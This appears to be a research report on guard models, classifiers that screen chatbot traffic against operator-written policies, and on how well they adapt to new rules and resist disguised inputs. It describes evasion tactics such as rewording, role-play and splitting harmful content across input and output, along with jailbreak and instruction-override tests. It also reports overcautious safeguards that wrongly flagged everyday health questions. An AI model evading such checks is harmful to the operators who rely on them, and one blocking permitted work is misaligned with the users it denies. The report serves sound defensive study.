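# Can guard models adapt to new safety policies without retraining and still withstand adversarial inputs?

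## What guard models do and what is being asked of them

A guard model, or guard, is a classifier that labels text as violating or not violating a safety policy. Companies that run chatbots and other products built on large language models use guards to screen what people send to the main model and the answers it writes. Most current guards are themselves general language models that developers have trained further on text with labels such as "safe" and "unsafe".

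The main model is usually trained to refuse harmful requests and refuses many without help. That training sometimes fails, so developers want a further check. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced two freely downloadable guard models, calls this approach "defense in depth" and counts classifiers among its long-standing layers.

Operators, meaning the companies and institutions that offer such a system to users, now want to write a new rule in plain words and have the guard apply it at once, without retraining. They also want the guard to keep catching violations that people disguise. It is far from obvious that one guard can do both.

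### Where a guard sits

*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) formally describes a guard as a function that takes a user's query and returns either "Safe" or one of K risk categories. If the result is "Safe", the query goes on to the main model. Otherwise, the system sends a fixed refusal. The paper's term for this is hard gating. When the guard and the main model follow different standards, the guard can block answers that the operator would have accepted. A softer arrangement gives the main model the guard's label and explanation along with the query and lets it work out a suitable answer.

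A guard placed in front of the main model receives only the request. Mistral's current documentation, *Moderation & Guardrailing*, describes guardrails of this kind, which run before the request reaches the model and return an error message instead of an answer if they find a violation. This saves computation because the main model doesn't have to run on blocked requests, but the guard can't check what the model would have answered.

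Other systems put the guard after the main model. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a research system that talks with patients but must not give them individual medical advice. A separate guardrail component screens every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain such advice. It makes at most three attempts per turn because the patient is waiting.

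A guard can also check a request and its reply together. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used to run one classifier on inputs and another on outputs. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, attackers exploited this separation, since a reply can look harmless until it is read with the request that produced it. The company replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the whole exchange.

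### Policies and taxonomies

The policy is the set of written rules that determines which content is a violation. For example, a health service's policy for its wellness chatbot might permit general wellness advice and forbid diagnoses. A user could ask how much sleep an adult needs, but a user who lists three symptoms and asks which illness they point to is asking for a diagnosis, which the policy forbids.

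Real policies are longer, and much of their text describes what they allow. A health policy in *GrandGuard* (2026), a paper on chatbots for elderly people, prohibits promoting home remedies as a replacement for conventional treatment of a serious condition. It permits general information, such as the common side effects of a cholesterol drug. It also permits suggesting gentle exercise, unless the user has mentioned a medical restriction that rules it out. A guard that only reacts to medical vocabulary would misclassify most of these cases.

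A taxonomy is a fixed list of risk categories. Mistral's moderation service has eleven, including violence, self-harm, personal data and health. The health category covers "detailed or tailored medical advice", which is close to what the health service needs but not the same. It includes requests for a diagnosis, but probably also a detailed explanation of how to ease a stiff back, which the service allows. The operator can make the guard stricter or more lenient about the whole category, but that does not move the line between wellness advice and diagnosis.

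A fixed-taxonomy guard uses categories that its developers set in training. OpenAI points out that such classifiers are trained on thousands of examples that people have labeled according to a policy, but are never given the policy itself. They have to infer the rule from what the "unsafe" examples have in common. When the policy changes, somebody has to produce new examples and train the classifier again. A policy-conditioned guard instead takes the policy as part of its input and is meant to change its verdict when the policy changes.

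*Shieldstral* (2026), Mistral's paper on a small policy-conditioned guard, explains why such guards matter to operators: content that is appropriate in a cybersecurity research tool could do serious harm on a mental health support platform, yet most existing guards give it the same label in both places. Some guards have built-in categories but can also take a policy. The full version of *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), for example, accepts an optional policy in natural language, which a user can write to redefine an existing category or add a new one.

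### From text to score to verdict

Inside most guards of this type the verdict begins as a number. *Shieldstral* is a convenient example because the calculation is short. The guard receives an instruction, a yes/no question that expresses the policy ("Does this content promote violence?") and the content itself. A language model assigns a value to every word or word fragment that could come next in a text. Here only two of those values matter: y, the value for "yes", and n, the value for "no". The score is

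score = exp(y) / (exp(y) + exp(n))

which always lies between 0 and 1. If the two values are equal the score is 0.5, and if "yes" leads by 2 it is about 0.88. Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Granite Guardian*, a family of guards from IBM, refine this slightly. They look at the twenty most likely next tokens and add up the probabilities of all variants of "yes" and "no" among them, so that a stray capital letter does not distort the result.

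The guard flags an item if its score is above the threshold, which reflects the operator's tolerance. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* gives the example of a children's education site and a request for a scary story about monsters that eat people. The request scores 0.531, so under the same policy the guard flags it at a threshold of 0.3 or 0.5 and lets it pass at 0.7.

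Changing the policy changes the guard's score for the same message. Mistral ran one abusive message through the guard three times, each time with a different question. The score was 0.007 for hate speech against a protected group, 0.998 for harassment and 0.798 for threats. A careful human reader would conclude roughly the same, since the message insults and threatens one person without mentioning any group.

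These scores, however, can differ between guards and between versions of the same guard, so a threshold chosen for one may not work for another. Mistral warns customers of its moderation service that it keeps improving the underlying model and that rules based on the raw scores may need recalibration.

### Counting the mistakes

To measure a guard, testers need content whose correct label they already have. Imagine that the health service tests its guard on 1,000 messages, of which human reviewers have marked 100 as requests for a diagnosis and 900 as permitted. With a threshold of 0.5, the invented results look like this:

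| | Guard flags | Guard passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Permitted | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of violating items that the guard flags (80 of 100, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of permitted items that the guard flags (45 of 900, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged items that violate the policy (80 of 125, or 64%). Unlike the other two measures, precision also depends on how common violations are in the test, and it drops when they are rare.

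F1 combines precision and recall in one figure, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives 71% for the table. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a guard cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything (perfect recall, poor precision) or by flagging only its single highest-confidence case.

F1 is the figure that papers on guards quote most readily, but two guards with the same F1 can treat users very differently. Suppose the service raises the threshold to 0.7, and the guard now flags 60 of the violating messages and 9 of the permitted ones. Recall falls to 60%, the false-positive rate falls to 1%, and precision rises to 87%, but F1 is still 71%. The guard used to stop four diagnosis requests in five and now misses twice as many violations, but it wrongly flags only one permitted message in a hundred instead of one in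 twenty.

One remedy is to fix the false-positive rate in advance and measure how much the guard catches within that limit. Padhi and colleagues report recall at false-positive rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, alongside the usual F1 at a threshold of 0.5. At a rate of 0.001, the guard wrongly flags one in every thousand permitted items. An operator with millions of ordinary users will probably learn more from recall at that rate than from any F1 score.

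### Where developers rely on guards in 2026

Large developers run guard models on live traffic, and their recent documents describe these guards as a condition for releasing their strongest models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) covers the first model the company has rated "critical" for cybersecurity capability. To protect against misuse, OpenAI combines the model's trained refusals, safety classifiers around the model, and later detection of abusive accounts. Another system of classifiers checks the model's reasoning and actions and stops what looks unauthorized. OpenAI concedes that these checks may interrupt legitimate work, including work not directly related to cybersecurity.

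*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's current design, which screens all traffic with a detector that reads the main model's internal activity and needs very little compute. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a more powerful stage. In one month of use on one Claude model's traffic, Anthropic measured a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries.

Guards for narrower dangers have been less precise. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a correction in August. The biology safeguards on the Claude Fable 5 model had been flagging everyday health questions, such as how to interpret lab results or understand symptoms, and sending them to a less capable model. In Anthropic's own testing, the update cut these transfers in biology by about 85%.

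The next model brought a similar correction in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the newest safeguards block 60% fewer harmless items than before, partly because the policy now lets users search for software vulnerabilities with the model, though not develop ways to exploit them. A false-positive rate is only meaningful relative to a policy, so some of the improvement came from changing the policy.

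Policies also change by design. When OpenAI releases a new model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns what the risks are in practice. Its internal guard reads the policy as input, so the company can change the rules faster than it could retrain a classifier. This takes a lot of compute, with reasoning about safety using as much as 16% of the total in some launches.

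### Two demands on the same guard

The health service's operator has just written the rule against diagnoses and wants it in force today, but there are no labelled examples. A general-purpose guard was probably trained on thousands of questions about symptoms labelled "safe", since a request for a diagnosis is harmless by most standards. To apply the new rule, the guard has to flag content it was trained to treat as safe, only because a few sentences of policy forbid it, and keep allowing the questions about sleep and diet.

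Then a user whose request for a diagnosis the guard has blocked tries again, disguising the request by rewording it or framing it as role-play. The new message is an adversarial input, which is content that someone has altered to escape the guard but that still violates the policy. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which the guard's verdicts remain correct after such alterations. The guard may have seen disguised requests in training, but those requests violated other rules, because this one did not exist yet.

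The research system for patients faced a milder version of this. Patients may understandably press for a diagnosis, and a model trained to be helpful may give in, so *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* does not rely on instructions to the main model alone. The system's developers had time to write a detailed definition of individualized medical advice, add numerous examples, and tune the wording on dialogues labelled by medical students. An operator who wants a new rule to work the same afternoon doesn't have time for that preparation.

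This operator wants zero-shot adaptation, in which the guard applies a policy absent from its training, with no retraining and no labelled examples. Researchers also use "zero-shot" for a much less demanding test, in which nobody tunes the guard for the benchmark but its training may already have covered the policy. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) evaluates four public guards "in zero-shot mode" in this weaker sense. One of the four comes from the same source as one of the eight benchmarks, and the paper includes it partly for that reason, to check how the guard performs on familiar material. *CourtGuard* (2026) has "Zero-Shot Policy Adaptation" in its title and uses the term in the stronger sense, for judgement under a rule that the system did not learn in training. A high "zero-shot F1" in a results table is therefore evidence of adaptation only if the guard's training did not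 cover the policies tested.

Researchers have noticed that operators need both abilities at once. *Gamma-Guard* (Lv, Zhao and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) ends its survey of earlier defences by observing that strengthening guards against adversarial inputs while keeping the flexibility of zero-shot evaluation "remains a core challenge" for safe deployment. The paper defines zero-shot evaluators as language models that can grade or moderate text without task-specific data. This sense of zero-shot is closer to what operators want than to a test without tuning. The paper proposes a small trainable add-on for existing guards, which addresses the robustness half of the problem, and tests it on three established safety benchmarks rather than on newly written policies.

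## How a guard applies a policy it was not trained on

A policy-conditioned guard receives the policy and the content together, but the policy may not affect the verdict. A language model that has learned to label violent text "unsafe" can keep doing so even when the policy permits it, and it will still be right on many test items. Developers therefore have to train the guard on examples that it can only label correctly by using the policy. They have become more thorough about this since 2023, when the first well-known guard of this type appeared.

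### Putting the categories in the prompt

Meta built Llama Guard by further training a 7-billion-parameter language model on labelled conversations. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, wrote the risk categories into the model's input, with a plain description of each, whereas the moderation services of the time each enforced one fixed policy. The input also contains the conversation, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's, and the required output format. The guard answers "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the codes of the violated categories. An operator can change the categories by editing the input text.

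Meta's testers labelled about 14,000 prompts and responses under six categories, and three quarters of these were used for training. If every training example had listed the same six categories, the guard could have learned to ignore the list. Inan and colleagues therefore removed random categories that an example did not violate and kept its label. In other cases they removed every category that the example violated and changed its label to "safe". They also shuffled the numbering so that the guard could not memorise which number belonged to which category.

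Changing the label creates what this report calls a flip pair, the same content under two policies that require opposite verdicts. A request for an illegal weapon is unsafe if the list includes weapons and safe if it doesn't. But the training used only six categories, so a guard can get all these examples right by checking whether a familiar heading is on the list, without using the description beneath it.

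Inan and colleagues tested the swap on 1,680 examples that OpenAI had labelled under its own moderation policy. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect guard.

| Categories in Llama Guard's prompt | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Its own six | 0.837 |
| OpenAI's, with short descriptions | 0.847 |
| OpenAI's, with descriptions and 2 to 4 examples each | 0.872 |

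OpenAI's moderation service, which was built for this policy, scored 0.856. Llama Guard scored nearly as high with the policy in its prompt and no examples, and Inan and colleagues conclude that adaptation through the prompt is effective. However, it scored only slightly lower with the wrong policy in its prompt. The two policies prohibit much of the same content, so a model can do well on this test largely by recognizing what is generally harmful. Adding examples raised the score more than switching to the right policy did, but an operator with a brand-new rule doesn't have examples.

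The problem is clearer with rules that have little to do with harm. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) gave Llama Guard 3, a later version of Llama Guard, their business-oriented test policies as an additional category. It reached an F1 of only 13.1%.

### Training a guard to answer the question asked

Mistral's Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter model, takes a single question instead of a list. For the health service, the question could be "Does this message ask for a diagnosis?" The accompanying instruction also sets how strict the guard should be, and the content it checks can be a message, a reply or an image. The guard computes a score by comparing its values for "yes" and "no", as described earlier.

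Mistral's developers used contrastive training to make the guard's answer depend on the question. They paired the same text with one question whose answer is "yes" and another whose answer is "no". If s is the probability the guard assigns to "yes", training penalises the guard by −log s for the first question and by −log(1 − s) for the second. A guard that ignored the question would give the same s both times, so its lowest possible total penalty would be 2 log 2, or about 1.39, at s = 0.5. It can get a lower penalty only by answering the two questions differently.

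Most of these pairs came from public safety datasets, which supplied 45.2 million text samples. For example, a message labelled as hate speech could appear with a question about hate speech, where the answer was "yes", and again with a question about a category it didn't violate, where the answer was "no". If the message attacked one group of people, the answer to a question about an unrelated group was also "no". The developers also generated many phrasings of the instructions and questions and chose among them at random. Because public labels are often wrong, they checked them with a language model and discarded the samples where the model's answer didn't match the label.

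Public datasets mostly distinguish broad categories, whereas an operator's policy may depend on a fine distinction. The developers therefore had a language model write 4.4 million more samples. In *Shieldstral*'s account, the model received a harmless text, a target category and a closely related category. It rewrote the text to violate the target category but not the related one, and wrote a question about each. For example, a harmless note about a new neighbour might become a post that publishes the neighbour's address. The answer to "Does this text expose private information?" would be "yes" and the answer to "Does this text impersonate someone?" would be "no", although both questions concern the misuse of someone's identity or data.

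The generated samples covered 73 narrow categories grouped under 11 broad ones. No developer can list every policy that operators will write, so the samples were meant to teach the guard to tell similar categories apart, in the hope that this skill would carry over to categories it had never encountered.

### What the generated data gained and cost

Mistral's developers tested this on categories they had designed separately from the training categories, with different names and boundaries. They compared a version trained only on public data, one trained on public and generated data, and a merged version. The last column shows F1 on the validation set of Aegis v2, an established safety dataset, to check whether the guard had become worse at ordinary moderation. All figures are percentages.

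| Version | Precision, new categories | Recall, new categories | F1, new categories | F1, Aegis v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data | 90.8 | 46.0 | 61.1 | 88.5 |
| Public and generated data | 75.9 | 95.0 | 84.4 | 87.1 |
| Merged | 92.0 | 85.7 | 88.7 | 88.0 |

Trained on public data alone, the guard missed more than half of the violations of the new categories. This was still better than the underlying model, which flagged nothing before safety training. The generated data raised F1 by 23.3 points but lowered it by 1.4 points on Aegis v2.

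The generated data also reduced precision from 90.8% to 75.9%, and *Shieldstral* does not explain why. The underlying model flagged nothing and was right 37.8% of the time, so about 38 of every 100 items did not violate the category in question. Given the precision and recall figures, the version trained on public data must have wrongly flagged about 3 of these 38 items. Adding the generated data doubled the number of violations the guard found, but it also raised the number of wrongly flagged items to about 19, a false-positive rate of around 50%.

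These items were difficult because most contained something harmful from a neighbouring category, so a guard that is even slightly biased towards "yes" will get many of them wrong. The training data may well have caused such a bias. Each rewritten text came with one "no" label, for the neighbouring category, but could come with several "yes" labels, because a text that violates a narrow category also violates the broader ones above it, and the developers added a sample for each level. If the guard learned that texts written in this style are usually labelled "yes", all its scores would rise, and more items would pass the fixed threshold of 0.5.

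The developers fixed this without further training by merging the parameters of three models: the version trained on both kinds of data (weight 0.6), the version trained on public data (0.3) and a general instruction-following model (0.1). The false-positive rate fell to roughly 12% by the same arithmetic, recall fell from 95.0% to 85.7%, and most of the loss on Aegis v2 disappeared. These results fit the explanation above, since the more cautious version would have lowered the scores of both violating and permitted items.

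The same language models wrote the generated training data and this validation set, so some of the 23-point gain may come from familiarity with their style. That familiarity probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the merged guard also reached an F1 of 91.3% on a separate test set written by other models. But the developers compared the training stages only on the validation set, so the share due to style is unknown.

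### Reasoning from the whole policy

A single yes/no question suits the rule against diagnoses, but it works poorly for a policy with many permissions and exceptions, such as the one on health advice for elderly users. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes the full written policy and writes out its reasoning in plain language, called a chain of thought, before it gives a label. The operator can set the amount of reasoning to low, medium or high.

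The guard comes in two sizes, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters, both fine-tuned from OpenAI's general gpt-oss models. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tests them with several policies in the input at once. An item counts as correct only if the guard's labels match the reference labels for every policy.

| Model | Multi-policy accuracy |
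|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal guard) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |

The larger guard's score of 46.3% means that it made at least one mistake on more than half of the items. Its accuracy on each policy would be higher. If each item came with five policies and the errors were independent, it would be about 86%, and with ten policies it would be about 93%. The report doesn't give the number of policies, so the actual per-policy accuracy is unknown. For an operator who has to enforce several policies at once, the stricter 46.3% is the relevant figure.

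The comparison with the general models is more informative. Training for policy-based classification raised the larger model's accuracy by about 14 points. The same training raised F1 only from 80.4% to 82.9% on OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset, where Llama Guard had also gained little from being given the right categories. A general model already does well on that dataset. The benefit of the training is much clearer when a guard has to keep several policies apart.

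OpenAI says classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for complex risks. It also says that reasoning takes time and computing power, which makes the model hard to apply to all content on a large platform. The company runs smaller classifiers first to select what its internal guard should examine.

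The same report includes jailbreak tests, but they test the models as chatbots rather than as guards. OpenAI inserted known attacks into requests for disallowed content and checked whether the models' replies were unsafe. The larger guard did slightly better than the general model it came from, and the smaller one did 1 to 5 points worse. These tests do not measure whether an attack makes the guard give a wrong label under a policy, which is the failure an operator has to worry about.

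OpenAI recommends the models only for classification and says it ran the chat tests because anyone can download the models and use them for other purposes. It also considers robustness to jailbreaks less important for these models because their recommended uses are internal. That is reasonable for chat replies, but a guard that runs internally still has to process whatever users send, including text written to mislead it.

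Another chat test comes closer to that situation. In it, a user message tries to make the model output a phrase that higher-ranking instructions forbid. The larger guard resisted in 72.8% of cases, against 78.0% for its general counterpart, and the smaller one in 51.2%, against 63.9%. OpenAI says more research is needed to understand why the guards tend to do worse on tests of this kind. The content that a guard screens can also contain instructions, so these results are a reason to run the same test in classification, but they don't show how well the guards would resist there.

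### Training on thousands of invented policies

OpenAI's report gives little detail on the policies used in training. Hoover and colleagues, from the University of Maryland and the bank Capital One, describe theirs at length. They wanted a guard that could enforce any rule a business might set for its chatbot, such as "Do not give discounts". Some of their rules require an action instead of forbidding one. For example, a chatbot might have to link to a customer survey at the end of every conversation, and it would break the rule by leaving the link out.

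The dataset began with about 500 handwritten rules, which language models expanded to 5,000. These rules were combined into 40,000 different policies, most with only a few rules and some with more than eighty, and a language model paraphrased the rules to vary their wording. For each policy, language models wrote a conversation between a customer and a company's chatbot. In some conversations, the customer tries to talk the chatbot into breaking a rule, sometimes successfully.

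Labelling the conversations was difficult because the task was meant to be hard even for the strong models that supplied the labels. Hoover and colleagues therefore split each policy into single rules and had GPT-4o judge the conversation against one rule at a time, which such models do best. If the conversation violated any rule, it was labelled a violation. Their guard, DynaGuard, then had to reach the same verdict when given all the rules at once. Human annotators checked 743 examples, chosen to be harder than average, and agreed with 92.6% of the labels.

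Training combined 40,000 of these examples with 40,000 from existing safety datasets. For two thirds of the examples, the guard learned to predict the label directly. With rules r, conversation x and label y, this means minimising

−log P(y | r, x)

For the remaining third, the target also included a written line of reasoning t before the label:

−log P(t, y | r, x)

The guard works in either mode, and the operator chooses the mode by fixing the first word of the output. The final training stage used reinforcement learning on 11,000 examples. The guard generated several answers to each, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely.

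Hoover and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on different data mixtures to find out how much the invented policies contributed. They measured F1 on WildGuard, an established safety benchmark, and on DynaBench, their own benchmark of rules absent from the training data.

| Training data | WildGuard | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 41.0% | 26.7% |
| Safety datasets | 79.6% | 33.3% |
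| Invented policies | 68.0% | 75.4% |
| Half of each, 40,000 examples | 77.2% | 66.7% |
| Half of each, 80,000 examples | 74.5% | 71.8% |

Training on safety data hardly helped the model follow new business rules. However, training on invented policies raised its WildGuard score by 27 points, even though those policies contained no list of safety categories. This suggests that comparing a conversation with a rule is a separate skill that ordinary safety training doesn't teach much. Every version that included invented policies still did worse on WildGuard than the version trained only on safety data, a drawback similar to Shieldstral's.

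When the model learned only labels from the invented policies, it scored 53.2% on WildGuard and 75.9% on DynaBench. Adding written reasoning and the reinforcement learning stage raised the WildGuard score to 68.0% and left the DynaBench score almost unchanged at 75.4%. Reasoning therefore seems to have helped most where the policies were unlike those in training, which is the case that matters to an operator with a new rule. But because both changes were made at once, reinforcement learning may account for part of the gain.

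### Rewarding complete verdicts

DynaGuard's label shows only that a conversation broke some rule, so an operator with a fifty-rule policy must still find out which rules were broken. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a guard to name every violated rule. AdaGuard mostly judges records of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or databases. Companies may differ on whether an agent can send a document, so the record alone is often not enough to determine whether the agent did anything wrong.

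The training set has 10,939 examples, far fewer than DynaGuard's, but its variations are more systematic. Feng and colleagues changed the order of the rules, their identifiers and the length of the policy, which ranges from 1 to 100 rules. Some added rules are relevant to the record without being violated. None of these changes affects whether the agent complied with a given rule, so the guard should reach the same conclusion each time, with only the identifiers updated. Llama Guard's shuffled category numbers served the same purpose on a much smaller scale.

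Other variations do change the verdict. Feng and colleagues kept the record fixed and altered a permission, condition, threshold or exception in the policy, or kept the policy fixed and altered what the agent did. For instance, a failed attempt to delete a file violates a rule against attempting to delete it, but not a rule against deleting it. A guard that judges only by a rule's general topic will get one of these cases wrong.

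After ordinary training on the labelled examples, AdaGuard went through reinforcement learning with a reward for complete verdicts. A reward based only on "violation" or "no violation" would give full marks to a guard that finds one broken rule and misses three others. Feng and colleagues compare the predicted list with the correct one and calculate two overlap scores. F_set measures how well the lists agree regardless of order, and F_seq also takes account of order. Both run from 0 to 1. The reward is

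- 1 for exactly the right list
- 0.8 + 0.15 × F_seq for the right rules in the wrong order
- −0.5 + F_set + 0.25 × F_seq for any other valid answer
- −1 for an invalid answer, such as one that names a rule not in the policy

Suppose an agent has broken rules 2 and 5. The formula gives these rewards:

| Guard's verdict | Reward |
|---|---|
| 2, 5 | 1 |
| 5, 2 | 0.875 |
| 2, 5, 7 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.33 |
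| No violation | −0.5 |

Missing one of the two rules lowers the reward more than adding a rule that the agent did not break. Long answers that are not exactly right receive a small further deduction. For every input, the guard generates eight answers, and training favours those with above-average rewards. The written analysis before the verdict is much longer than the verdict and would normally dominate the training signal, so Feng and colleagues fix the verdict's share of the weight at two thirds.

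On the 1,000 test examples from the same collection, the 8-billion-parameter version correctly classified 89.5% as violating or compliant and named exactly the right rules in 77.1%. With policies of more than 50 rules, it still named exactly the right rules in 77.2%. It is less clear how much the elaborate reward contributed, because the same model had already reached 88.4% and 76.2% before reinforcement learning. The 4-billion-parameter version's accuracy fell slightly after it, from 89.9% to 89.3%. Feng and colleagues ran each evaluation once, changed some details of the procedure between the two stages and did not test the parts of the method separately. Most of AdaGuard's ability probably comes from the varied examples.

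They also ran AdaGuard and DynaGuard on each other's tests, which gives the best evidence here of how well such training generalizes. The figures are for the 8-billion-parameter versions. About half of the items in each test are violations, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Guard | Accuracy on AdaGuard's test | Accuracy on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard | 89.5% | 76.8% |
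| DynaGuard | 64.1% | 80.1% |

Each guard performs best on the kind of policy its own developers wrote. DynaGuard's performance drops sharply on AdaGuard's test, partly because DynaGuard was trained on conversations and most of that test consists of agents using tools. AdaGuard's performance dropped less on policies from other developers, but Feng and colleagues state that this result does not establish zero-shot transfer. Both guards can apply rules that were not in their training data, but how well they do so depends on how closely the new rules and content resemble that data.

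### Speed, explanations and wording

An operator choosing between these designs has to consider how much delay is acceptable, whether anyone will read the guard's reasons, and how carefully staff can write the policy.

| Guard | Form of the policy | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | List of categories | Label and category codes |
| Shieldstral | One yes/no question | Score |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | One or more written policies | Reasoning, then label |
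| DynaGuard | List of rules | Label, with optional reasoning before it or explanation after it |
| AdaGuard | List of rules | Analysis, then identifiers of violated rules |

None of the papers compares the speed of these guards on the same hardware, but output length gives a rough idea, because a language model runs once for every token it generates. Shieldstral generates one token, while in the tests by Feng and colleagues, AdaGuard could generate up to 512 and DynaGuard up to 1,024, though actual answers may have been shorter. gpt-oss-safeguard also generates its reasoning first, and it is at least six times the size of Shieldstral.

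Guards that reason before answering are slower but can be more accurate. On Mistral's test of new categories, the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard reached an F1 of 94.1%, against Shieldstral's 91.3%. Reasoning may not explain the difference, because gpt-oss-safeguard also has more parameters and received more detailed policies. DynaGuard allows a cleaner comparison because the same model runs with and without reasoning. Its F1 on DynaBench was 73.1% with reasoning and 72.5% without, a gain of only 0.6 points for the extra time.

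Shieldstral's speed advantage shrinks when a policy has many rules. It answers one question per run, so an operator with twenty rules needs twenty runs or has to combine several rules into one question. Guards that accept a list of rules can check all twenty in one run.

An operator cannot tell from a score why the guard flagged an item. The other recent designs produce written explanations, which Hoover and colleagues show can be useful. They had an 8-billion-parameter chat model follow instructions with precise formal requirements. DynaGuard checked the results and explained any violation, and the chat model then tried again. Its accuracy rose from 57.3% to 63.8%, whereas feedback from three other guards brought no improvement.

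A guard's explanation can be useful without accurately describing how the guard reached its verdict. In DynaGuard's fast mode, the explanation comes after the label, so it can't have influenced the label. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented content, including statements that do not reflect the policy it was given. AdaGuard's reward covers the list of violated rules but not the accuracy of the analysis. The list is easier to audit than the analysis because a reviewer can look up each listed rule and check whether the agent broke it.

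All these guards depend on how the operator words the policy, but the papers report little about how much. Mistral's developers trained Shieldstral on many phrasings of each question but tested it with one fixed question per category. The health service could ask "Does this message request a diagnosis?" or "Does the user want to know what illness they have?" For a message such as "Could this rash be shingles?", the two questions might produce different scores, and the published F1 doesn't measure that difference. AdaGuard's training covers changes in the order and numbering of rules, but its results don't show how often reordering alone changes a verdict.

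The 8-billion-parameter version of DynaGuard was wrong 60.7% of the time on test policies chosen because their rules had several clauses. Hoover and colleagues had found that even GPT-4o, a much stronger model, labels most reliably when it judges one rule at a time. Splitting a long rule into short ones would therefore probably help, as long as each exception stays with the rule it limits.

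## How to tell whether a guard follows a new policy

The policies in the tests described so far were all new to the guards, but some differed from the training data much more than others. A high score may also have little to do with the policy, as with Llama Guard on OpenAI's policy. Before trusting a score, an operator therefore has to know how much the test policies differed from the training data and whether a guard that ignored those policies could have scored just as well.

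### Four degrees of novelty

A new policy can differ from the training policies in its wording, where it draws the line, how it groups harms, or what kind of thing it forbids.

| What is new | Rule in training | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Does this message request a diagnosis?" | "Does the user want to know what illness they have?" |
| Boundary or exception | No nudity, except in art | No nudity, except in medical images |
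| Grouping | One class for all crime | Separate classes for property crime, cybercrime and drug crime |
| Kind of violation | No violence, hate speech or other harmful content | "Do not give discounts" |

Rewording a rule without changing its meaning doesn't change the correct verdicts. A guard that still applies the old rule it learned in training would get every verdict right, so a test with reworded rules only shows whether the new phrasing causes errors.

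Moving a policy's boundary reverses some verdicts, even though the concepts are all familiar to the guard. Under the new nudity rule in the table, an anatomical photograph becomes acceptable and a nude painting becomes a violation. Training makes these cases harder for the guard, because it learned verdicts that are now wrong. The health service's ban on diagnoses also moves a boundary.

Regrouping categories changes their names and sizes more than it changes what counts as harmful. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) describes a test with five image policies whose category lists differ in size and detail. The guard trains on one and then has to apply the others. If it only has to decide whether an image violates anything on the list, it can probably do quite well with a general sense of harm.

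That general sense doesn't help with a kind of violation that was absent from training. A discount isn't harmful, for example, so a guard can know that discounts are forbidden only by reading the policy. *CourtGuard* reports a test on another such violation, vandalism of Wikipedia articles. *SafePyramid* (2026) goes furthest by using policies about entirely fictional concepts, so a guard can't get the answer from general knowledge or existing safety taxonomies.

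The four degrees are not a strict ranking of difficulty. A one-line ban on discounts may well be easier to apply than a subtle exception to a familiar rule.

### Why F1 can hide a guard that ignores the policy

Suppose testers collect ten messages in which users ask for a diagnosis. They run each message under two policies: the wellness chatbot's, which forbids diagnoses, and that of a tool for doctors, which permits them. This makes ten flip pairs, or twenty items, of which ten are violations. Four imaginary guards would score as follows:

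| Guard | Items right | F1 | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 10 of 20 | 67% | 0 of 10 |
| Flags the same five messages under both policies | 10 of 20 | 50% | 0 of 10 |
| Answers at random | about 10 of 20 | about 50% | 2 or 3 of 10 |
| Follows the policy, but misses one violation and wrongly flags one other message | 18 of 20 | 90% | 8 of 10 |

When each pair of test items puts the same content under two policies that require opposite verdicts, a guard that gives the same verdict under both gets half of the items right and none of the pairs. Its F1 can still reach 67%, which looks respectable. Random answers would get both items in a pair right 25% of the time, so a pair score far below that points to rigid verdicts and not just frequent mistakes.

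*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) tests whether guards notice that an AI agent has broken a written policy. Llama Guard 2 had an accuracy of 57.5% and an F1 of 0.2%, while Llama Guard 3 had an accuracy of 42.5% and an F1 of 59.5%. The newer version's much higher F1 doesn't show that it applied the policy better. If 42.5% of the items are violations, a guard that flagged every item would have an accuracy of 42.5% and an F1 of 59.6%. Llama Guard 3 evidently flagged almost everything and Llama Guard 2 almost nothing, so neither result suggests that the policy made any difference.

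F1 can also underrate a guard that does follow the policy, because the labels in an older benchmark reflect the rules of the people who made it. *CourtGuard*'s developers checked samples from several benchmarks and reversed the labels that contradicted the policy they were testing. They note that the original labels may have been correct under the policy the benchmark assumed.

Testers can make flip pairs from existing content. For *SingGuard* (2026), a guard for text and images, the developers took existing datasets and added or deleted rules so that the same content required different verdicts. Doing both matters because if testers only delete the rule that an item violates, the correct verdict is always "permitted", and a guard that never flags anything would pass.

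### The same image under different policies

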